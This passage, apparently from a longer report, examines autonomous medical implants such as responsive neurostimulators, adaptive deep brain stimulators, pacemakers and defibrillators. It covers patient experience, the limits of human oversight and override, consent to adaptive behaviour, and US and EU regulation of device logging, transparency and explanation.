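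Researchers at the University of California observed clinic visits and interviewed 12 RNS patients and their caregivers for *Closed-Loop Neuromodulation and Self-Perception in Clinical Treatment of Refractory Epilepsy*. Participants generally did not attribute changes in personality or self-perception to the implant. This is reassuring about RNS, but it is designed to treat seizures, not to change mood.

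The implant changed how patients understood their illness. Its recordings gave them and their doctors a shared vocabulary. According to the publisher's announcement, *Epilepsy brain implant does not transform patients’ sense of self or personality*, the recordings could also make patients doubt themselves, because a record that did not match a patient's account might seem to discredit it. Such a mismatch can affect practical decisions, such as whether a doctor considers the patient safe to drive. RNS keeps only a small share of its recordings, so the lack of a recorded seizure is weak evidence that the patient is mistaken.

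Some patients want to see more. Haeusermann, Liu and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 RNS users, possibly including some of the same people, for *Patient experiences of resection versus responsive neurostimulation for drug-resistant epilepsy*. One was upset that, after having brain surgery, they saw nothing about its effects until their next appointment three months later.

Another patient in that study stopped having seizures after the operation, before the team had switched on stimulation. If the team had switched it on immediately, the patient and the doctors would probably have credited the stimulation with the improvement. Patients and doctors therefore cannot reliably judge what a device is doing from how the patient feels.

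Whether patients can feel the device act seems to depend on the condition it treats. In *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology*, Haag, Starke and colleagues reviewed 66 clinical studies. In three of them, with 11 participants in total, patients reportedly did not notice the system. In another three, with six participants in total, patients could tell whether it was on or off. All six had essential tremor, which causes visible shaking, so they may have noticed the shaking return rather than felt the stimulation.

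HMP Global Learning Network reported that more than two-thirds of participants in the ADAPT-PD trial preferred adaptive stimulation to their previous settings. Their preference matters in choosing a treatment, but it had little relation to how many good hours each mode gave them, so it is poor evidence that they could tell how well the algorithm was working.

People can also react very differently to the same device. *Embodiment and Estrangement* reports on six people with an implant that forecast seizures. One woman said "it became me" and that she felt more confident and able to make decisions. Another patient had the opposite experience. The implant gave warnings and patients decided what to do, so these reports may not apply to a device that acts by itself.

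### What prospective patients and the public expect

People who have never used a closed-loop implant can describe their hopes and fears about it, but not what using one is like. Klein and colleagues asked 15 people with conventional DBS about a hypothetical closed-loop version. According to the review *Using brain-computer interfaces*, some welcomed the idea and others feared it would distort their sense of self. Some worried that other people would hold the device responsible for what they said or did.

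These worries seem to have had little influence on decisions about joining a trial. Outram, Muñoz and colleagues (2021), in *Patient, Caregiver, and Decliner Perspectives on Whether to Enroll*, interviewed 21 patients in adaptive DBS trials, 20 caregivers and 10 people who had declined to take part. Of the 41 patients and caregivers, 27 hoped for symptom relief. Those who declined gave mainly practical reasons, although some did not want to be the first to try the technology.

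Researchers seem more concerned. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57% of them brought up patients' autonomy and control. But the two groups answered different questions, and a patient with severe symptoms may accept a loss of control and still be troubled by it.

Attitudes also vary within the public. For *Factors Mediating Public Perceptions of Therapeutic Closed-Loop Brain Implants*, Dada, Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,047 Americans about hypothetical treatments. For epilepsy, Black respondents' odds of preferring an implant to surgery that removes brain tissue were 0.28 times those of white respondents. Concerns about privacy and hacking explained part of the gap. For mood disorders, where the alternative was medication, concern about changes to core traits played a part.

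### Why nobody can approve each decision

Eight of the interviewed clinicians said that AI should support clinical judgement, not replace it. But an implant usually acts too quickly for a clinician to judge each action first. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react even to a simple signal they expect, and in that time Medtronic's single-threshold mode can move the current from one limit to the other.

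These devices also make too many decisions for a person to review each one. A pacemaker set to 60 beats a minute decides at least 86,400 times a day whether to send a pulse. RNS acts less often, but reviewing 950 detections a day at ten seconds each would take more than two and a half hours per patient. Patients could not do this themselves, because they may be asleep, unconscious or having a seizure. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) add in *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference* that waiting for a doctor's approval could be harmful when a device has to prevent a seizure.

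Clinicians can still approve the rule and its limits in advance, review a sample of decisions afterwards, and approve slow changes one at a time. For example, a device could adjust its current within the permitted range by itself but wait for the next visit before adopting a new threshold. NeuroXplain follows this approach for recommended settings. It would suit a speech decoder less well, because it may need retraining between visits to stay accurate.

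### What patients can override

Patients cannot approve an action in advance, but they can sometimes stop or change what the device does next.

| Control | What it does | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet over a pacemaker | Usually makes it pace at a fixed rate | If the heart is also beating by itself, a badly timed pulse can, in rare cases, set off a dangerous rhythm |
| Magnet over a defibrillator | In most models, stops treatment of fast rhythms | If the rhythm is dangerous, the patient gets no shock |
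| Magnet over an RNS implant | A swipe marks a recording, and holding it in place pauses stimulation | The patient has no stimulation if a seizure begins |
| Handheld controller for DBS | Turns stimulation on or off | Symptoms return, and in rare cases a sudden stop is life-threatening |
| Switch from adaptive to fixed DBS, if a clinician has set it up | Keeps the current constant | The stored current may be too strong or too weak for the patient's present condition |

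Some devices, such as Boston Scientific's pacemakers in Safety Mode, do not respond to a magnet. Patients therefore need to know in advance how their own device responds and when their doctor wants them to use a magnet.

Knowing when to use it is harder. A magnet might have spared Karen Sandler some of her needless shocks, but she would first have had to know that her heart rhythm was harmless, and the defibrillator had classified it wrongly. Tesink and colleagues similarly argue that doctors and patients may be able to switch off a brain stimulator but not know that there is a reason to.

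Patients with DBS do not necessarily want to adjust the settings themselves. In *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021) interviewed 52 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery for conventional, fixed stimulation, and again three and six months afterwards. They expected patients' desire for control of their stimulation to increase, but it fell, even as patients felt more in control of their lives.

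The researchers analysed full interviews from 39 of the patients. The number who gave reasons for wanting primary control of the stimulator fell from 19 before surgery to 12 six months later, while the number who gave reasons for wanting only an on-off switch rose from 21 to 30. Patients could give both kinds of reason. Many trusted the clinical team or feared harming themselves, but that trust might not extend to an algorithm.

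Schopp and colleagues argue that patients should always be able to switch off a brain stimulator. They also want the device to record any change a patient makes to its sensors, because an engineer might otherwise mistake a deliberate gap in the data for a fault.

### Whether a device can interfere with a mind

An off switch may be of little use if stimulation changes the patient's judgement about whether to use it. Tesink and colleagues imagine a woman with an implant that learns to treat her depression. She agrees to stimulation that affects the serotonin system, which her earlier medication targeted. Months later, the algorithm begins to stimulate the brain's dopamine reward circuits instead. This prevents a depressive episode but makes her euphoric and less able to control her impulses.

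Philosophers disagree about whether the device has wronged patient X. Many believe that people have a right not to have their minds altered without consent, but they usually understand it as a right against other moral agents. Lightning that triggers a seizure, for example, violates nobody's rights. On that understanding, the device could violate patient X's rights only if it were a moral agent separate from her.

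A strict definition of moral agency requires consciousness, which would probably exclude any present implant. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders require only that a system be autonomous, interactive and adaptive, and that its actions have moral consequences. Tesink and colleagues adopt a definition of this kind for the sake of argument, and add that a device could violate a right without being to blame for it. But this definition is very broad. A pacemaker acts without anyone's approval, responds to the heart and can adjust its own output, yet few people would call it a moral agent.

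If the device is an agent, the answer depends on its relationship to the patient.

| View | How it sees the device | What follows for patient X |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | Separate from the patient | It may have violated her rights |
| One agent | Part of the patient's own agency | No violation, as when an unwanted memory comes to mind |
| Hybrid | Sometimes separate, sometimes acting jointly with the patient | Depends on whether they were acting jointly at the time |

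Under the one-agent view, the more a device shaped a patient's thoughts and actions, the stronger the case would be for treating it as part of the patient, so the patient would lose protection as the device's influence grew. The hybrid view avoids this problem only if someone can tell when the patient and device are acting together, which Tesink and colleagues accept may be difficult.

The dispute affects who should be held responsible more than what clinicians should do. On any of the three views, patient X's doctor would have good reason to stop the stimulation. But if the device had violated the patient's rights and the doctor knowingly left it running, the doctor would be complicit. If there was no separate agent, critics would have to show that the doctor had been negligent.

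One can also argue that the people who built and programmed the device are responsible for the wrong. Tesink and colleagues object that designers and doctors have less control as the algorithm learns, but this objection is weaker for an implant than for many other AI systems. Electrodes stimulate mainly the tissue near them, so where a surgeon places them largely determines which circuits the device can reach. Engineers also choose which settings the algorithm may change, and by how much.

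### Consent to behaviour nobody can foresee

Patient X had agreed to a device that adapted its stimulation, but her consent probably did not cover everything the device might do. Tesink and colleagues compare her case to that of a patient who agrees to have an ovarian cyst removed. If the surgeon notices another problem that is not life-threatening, the surgeon should normally ask before operating on it.

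A patient can consent to a range of device behaviour without being able to foresee each action. For an adaptive stimulator, that range could cover the brain areas it may stimulate, the maximum current and the settings the algorithm may change. Clinicians can let patients experience part of the range in advance, for example by testing the maximum current during a visit. If patient X had agreed only to stimulation of particular circuits, the device should have been unable to stimulate others without her new consent.

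Some uncertainty remains because a short test in the clinic cannot reveal a change in mood that develops over months, and a current within its limits can still have an unexpected effect on the mind. The patient also needs to know who will look for such effects, how often, and what would lead the clinic to stop the treatment. If the treatment could impair the patient's judgement, the plan could name a relative or friend whose concerns would prompt a review.

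Published trials contain little evidence about how well patients understand such arrangements. Most of the 66 studies that Haag and colleagues reviewed reported obtaining consent, but only five examined how patients made the decision. Participants in Klein and colleagues' study said it would be hard for them, and for people with cognitive impairments, to understand all the risks of a closed-loop device. Patients may also need to consent again when a device is updated. A clinic would have reason to ask before installing software that widened the permitted range of stimulation, but not before correcting a misleading battery display.

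## What regulators require makers to test and disclose

Before a clinic can offer an autonomous implant, the maker must convince a regulator, or in Europe an authorised private assessor, that the device is safe enough to sell. These reviewers can demand far more information than patients or doctors can obtain, but they work mostly from the maker's own documents and tests, and the public sees a summary.

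### Premarket approval in the United States

The FDA places pacemakers, defibrillators and implanted brain stimulators in Class III, its highest risk class. A maker normally needs premarket approval to sell one, which requires reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. NeuroPace obtained approval for its RNS brain stimulator in November 2013.

The application includes laboratory, animal and clinical results, and a file on the software. Since 2023, the FDA has recommended its more detailed "enhanced" file for any device whose software could kill or seriously injure someone if it failed, a category that includes most autonomous implants.

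| Part of the software file | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| Requirements | What the device should do, such as the longest permitted gap between beats |
| Risk analysis | Which failures the maker considered, and how the device limits the harm |
| Architecture and detailed design | How the parts of the software affect one another |
| Test plans and results | Whether the maker tested each requirement, and what happened |
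| Unresolved faults | Which known errors remain, and why the maker considers them acceptable |

Source code is not a standard part of this file, although the FDA can ask for more information. This weakens Medtronic's argument that patients do not need the code because the FDA reviews the software. A reviewer can notice that a requirement has no matching test, but will find it much harder to notice a hazard that the maker never thought of, because it will be missing from the requirements, the risk analysis and the tests. Karen Sandler's pregnancy may have been such a case.

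The FDA can also inspect the factory and consult a panel of outside experts. After approval it publishes its decision, the labelling and a Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data, which describes the device, the trials and the side effects. Trade secrets stay confidential, so the FDA generally does not publish the detailed design or the test plans. A cardiologist can learn from the summary how often patients in a trial received inappropriate shocks, but not how the maker tested the rule that caused them.

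### How makers change an approved device

A maker must usually file a supplement and wait for the FDA's approval before changing an approved implant in a way that affects safety or effectiveness. It can make some changes that improve safety while the FDA reviews them, and it reports minor changes in a periodic report.

Between 1979 and 2012, the FDA approved 77 original applications for heart implants and 5,829 supplements to them, with a median of 50 supplements per application, according to *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices via Original and Supplement Premarket Approval Pathways* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014). Many supplements concerned manufacturing or labelling and did not change how the device makes decisions. Even so, a patient may receive a device several generations removed from the one in the original trial. The FDA publishes a full summary only for original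 approvals and for supplements that need substantial new clinical data. For most others, the public gets a short database entry, which may show that the software changed but seldom how.

Supplements work better for firmware that changes once a year than for a model that engineers retrain every month. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve a series of changes in advance. The plan sets out which modifications the maker will make and how it will assess them, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The FDA first finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*. It issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

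A hypothetical stimulator uses a learned seizure detector. Its approved plan allows the maker to retrain the same network on new recordings if the network keeps at least 80% sensitivity and at least 90% specificity on a fixed set of test recordings.

| Change | Result | Covered by the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on 5,000 more recordings | Sensitivity 84%, specificity 91% | Yes, so the maker can release it without a new supplement |
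| Use the detector to trigger treatment for depression | New medical purpose | No, so the maker must apply to the FDA |

A retrained version with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 87% would also fall outside the plan, even if some doctors would prefer it. The maker would have to go back to the FDA or keep the old version.

A plan of this kind makes an audit easier because the maker has to commit to the test before seeing the result. It works less well for a speech decoder that retrains itself while its user is talking. A plan can cover automatic changes in a single patient, but nobody would test each new version before it ran, so the plan's limits would have to substitute for that testing.

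### The FDA's guidance on AI

The FDA published its broader guidance on AI in devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), as a draft in January 2025, and still labelled it "not for implementation" in July 2026. The final version is on the B-list of the FDA's device centre, which means the centre will publish it if resources allow. The draft covers what makers should submit about an AI-enabled device and how they should manage the device after approval. It includes an example "model card", a short standard summary of a model for users.

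In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the British MHRA also published joint principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. The regulators recommend that makers consider who needs what information and when, and explain the logic behind an output where they can. Neither the principles nor the guidance is legally binding, though a maker that ignores them may face more questions during review.

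Regulation of devices built on generative AI is at an even earlier stage. The FDA (2026) released a discussion paper on them in August, and National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that it is neither policy nor draft guidance. The discussion paper suggests matching the level of scrutiny to a device's clinical significance and autonomy. Most implants in this field use no generative AI, but a speech interface whose language models help compose the user's sentences might qualify. The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, published its report *GenAI*, and the commenters disagreed with one another.

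### What public summaries leave out

*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the public summaries of 1,012 AI-enabled devices on 17 items, such as where the training data came from and how accurate the model was. The average score was 3.3. Scores rose by only 0.88 points after the FDA and its partners published principles for good machine learning practice in 2021. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no measure of performance.

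European products do not look much better. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr et al., 2024) scored the public documents for 14 radiology products. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the possible points, with a median of 29.1%.

Almost none of these devices are autonomous implants. The European sample contained none, and most of the American devices analyse medical images. Nearly all of those reached the market through 510(k) clearance, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. High-risk implants normally need premarket approval, which only a handful of the 1,012 devices had. Summaries for devices with premarket approval are usually much longer, so a score of 3.3 would probably be too low for them. The studies also measured only what the public can read, and a maker may have given the FDA information that never appeared in the summary.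 No comparable score exists for implants that run fixed rules, because the samples contained only products that count as AI.

### Two European laws for one device

In the European Union, a maker submits its implant to a notified body, usually a private organisation, that national authorities have approved to assess products. The Medical Devices Regulation puts devices like pacemakers and brain stimulators in the highest risk class. The notified body examines the design file and clinical evidence, and the maker must publish a summary that includes a part written for patients.

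Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues explain in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2022) that these rules apply to all medical software, whether or not it learns. The maker must define the intended use, manage risks over the product's whole life, and verify and validate the software. For a learned model, assessors can look at the training data and training procedure as well as the finished model. Assessors varied in how thoroughly they did this because each interpreted the law for itself. Petersen and colleagues' survey excludes closed-loop devices without a human in the loop, which are the hardest case.

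The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems. These duties will apply to an AI system that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, if device law requires an outside assessment. Any implant with a learned controller would almost certainly qualify. Three of the duties directly concern opacity.

| Duty | What the maker must provide | Difficulty in an implant |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | Automatic recording of relevant events throughout the system's life | Little memory and power |
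| Information (Article 13) | Instructions covering accuracy, limitations, how to interpret outputs and how to read the logs | A general description cannot explain one particular pulse |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Means for people to notice problems and to override or stop the system | The device acts before anyone can intervene |

The Act does not specify which events an implant must record, but the purposes it gives for recording include spotting risks and monitoring the product after sale. The ten-minute averages that Medtronic's stimulator keeps would serve those purposes poorly, since they may not reveal a full minute at the maximum current. A short record of each change in current would be more useful.

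Makers must give most of the information to the "deployer", the organisation or professional that uses the system. Sovrano, Lognoul and Vilone (2024), in *Aligning XAI with EU Regulations for Smart Biomedical Devices*, note that this term excludes personal, non-professional use. A hospital would therefore receive the instructions, while a patient at home would depend on device law, which requires language a layperson can understand. The Act also includes a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but only for a separate list of uses such as credit scoring and hiring, so having an implant that contains AI does not by itself give a patient this right.

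### The new dates

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

During the negotiations, the industry lobbied for device makers to follow only device law. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that Parliament backed this idea but the final compromise dropped it. Only machinery moved to the part of the Act where most duties no longer apply directly, so AI-enabled medical devices will have to meet both device law and the Act.

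The overlap may still shrink, because by 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify which duties it will limit where device law already gives equal or better protection. It could limit the duties on logging, information and oversight. Device law has detailed rules on instructions but no general duty to record a device's decisions, so the case for limiting the logging duty looks weakest.

A maker that lawfully sells even one unit of a model before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. For example, if a maker launches a learned stimulator in June 2028, a surgeon implants one in 2032 and the battery lasts ten years, the patient could rely until 2042 on an AI system that never had to meet the Act's logging requirement. This exemption also gives makers a reason to avoid redesigns, including ones that would improve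 the records. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but it is unclear whether an implant would count just because a public hospital fitted it.

A separate proposal could change all of this before 2028. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would revise device law and move medical devices to the same part of the AI Act as machinery. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that few of the Act's articles apply there, and that those on logging, information and oversight do not. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* explains that the Commission would instead have to take the Act's requirements into account when it wrote detailed rules under device law. The German Medical Association (2026) fears legal uncertainty and less safety for patients,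 and wants legislators either to drop the move or to copy the duties into device law.

The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the committee supports removing duplicate requirements and wants the Commission to write rules tailored to AI devices. It also wants hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk AI devices. The full Parliament is expected to vote in mid-December, and negotiations with member states would follow. Makers designing implants today know when the AI duties will take effect, but the final requirements are not yet settled.

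### Is a fixed threshold artificial intelligence?

All of this applies only if the implant contains an AI system as the Act defines it. The dual-threshold mode of Medtronic's stimulator, which adjusts the current according to beta power, is a good test of that definition.

| Part of the definition | Dual-threshold stimulator |
|---|---|
| Runs on a machine | Yes |
| Has some autonomy | Yes, it changes the current by itself |
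| May adapt after deployment | Optional, and here the rule stays the same |
| Produces outputs that influence its surroundings | Yes, a current in the brain |
| Infers from its input how to generate those outputs | Probably not, since it compares a number with thresholds that clinicians chose |

The last row is decisive because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined solely by people. The stimulator is therefore very probably not an AI system under the Act, even though it changes its own output all day.

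It is less clear whether other devices count as AI. The implants in the San Francisco gait study ran a rule as simple as Medtronic's, but its numbers came from a computer search of patients' recordings. Engineers design a defibrillator's discriminators, but these combine several kinds of evidence to classify a rhythm, somewhat like an expert system. The 2026 amendment lists "expert and knowledge-based systems" among the types of AI that notified bodies may assess, so a device without machine learning could still count as AI. The Commission's guidance on the definition is not binding, and its guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still a draft in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

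If a rule falls outside the definition, the maker still has most of its other duties.

| Duty in the European Union | Fixed rule | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management, testing and clinical evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions on performance, side effects and remaining risks | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Logging and human oversight under the AI Act | No | From August 2028, unless the law changes |
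| Explanation under data-protection law | Possibly | Possibly |

This division does not depend on complexity. A defibrillator with dozens of interacting settings may be exempt from the logging duty, while a detector with eight weights and a threshold may be subject to it because a computer fitted the weights. The hidden limit that blocked a Swiss patient's pacing pulses was a fixed number in ordinary firmware, so the AI Act would not have helped reveal it. Legislators who want a record of what implants do would reach more patients by putting the logging duty into device law, where it would cover both hand-written and computer-fitted rules.

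### Data protection and the right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies special safeguards when a decision about a person relies solely on automated processing of personal data and has a legal or similarly significant effect, whether or not the software counts as AI. The person is then entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved.

Sovrano and colleagues use RNS as their test case. They argue that these safeguards apply to it in principle because it processes sensitive data, stimulates without human approval, and could cause pain or disturb the senses if a pulse were badly timed or misplaced. They contrast it with a spinal cord stimulator whose settings patients can adjust, which they class as only partly automatic and so outside the GDPR's rules on explanation. This contrast does not hold for every model, since some newer spinal cord stimulators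 adjust their own output.

They also treat RNS as a high-risk AI system because device law requires an outside assessment. But the Act applies only to AI, and they don't first show that RNS qualifies. Its detectors compare measurements such as line length with thresholds that physicians set. The high-risk label would fit a future version with a learned detector better than the device in use.

The GDPR argument is stronger but untested. A pulse lasting a tenth of a second, one of hundreds that day, may not count as a decision with a significant effect, though a defibrillator shock much more clearly would. It is also unclear who would have to provide the explanation. The law puts the duty on whoever determines why and how the data are processed, which could be the maker or the hospital, while the processing happens inside the patient.

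If the duty does apply, it could be demanding. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a person can require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula alone is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a court or regulator, which then weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. That would give a European patient a stronger position than Hugo Campos had when he asked Medtronic for his data.

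To help makers comply, Sovrano and colleagues derived eleven goals from the three laws, such as understanding why the system took a decision or how to contest it, and matched them with explanation methods based on the kind of question each method can answer. For RNS they recommend either a surrogate (a readable model that imitates the opaque one) or a mixture of counterfactuals, extracted rules and overall feature rankings. They found no method that explains the consequences of a decision, so people have to explain those themselves. They did not test whether the methods' answers were correct or whether patients understood them.

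A surrogate would add little for the current RNS, because the device's rule is already readable. A patient who asked why the device stimulated at 3 p.m. would need the settings and the recording from that moment, but the device has usually overwritten the recording. A right to an explanation is therefore of little use without a duty to keep the records it depends on.

### What incident reports add

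Regulators learn about many faults only after thousands of people have received the device. In the United States, a maker must normally report a death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction within 30 days of learning about it. The limit in the European Union is 15 days for most serious incidents and 10 for a death. The FDA publishes individual reports in a searchable database and also publishes recall notices.

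The main advantage of recalls is that they draw on many more devices than a trial does. The battery fault in Boston Scientific's ACCOLADE pacemakers had affected about 0.07% of them by September 2025. At that rate, one or two cases would be expected among 2,000 trial patients, and probably none would have appeared during the trial, because trials rarely last until the batteries age. Recalls also expose causes that extend beyond what a software file covers, such as the badly assembled batteries that led pacemakers to enter Safety Mode.

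Reports are a poor guide to how common a fault is, because someone has to notice the event and suspect the device. That was unlikely with the unlogged pauses in Medtronic's pacemakers. One event can produce several reports while others produce none, and the database does not record how many people use each device without trouble.

American rules leave another gap because they define a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A defibrillator that applies its rule correctly but shocks a patient for a harmless rhythm may not have malfunctioned, so the maker might have to report the shock only if it seriously injured the patient. Likewise, no one would ordinarily have to report that an adaptive stimulator's current stayed at one limit for long periods, as it did in some patients in Berlin.
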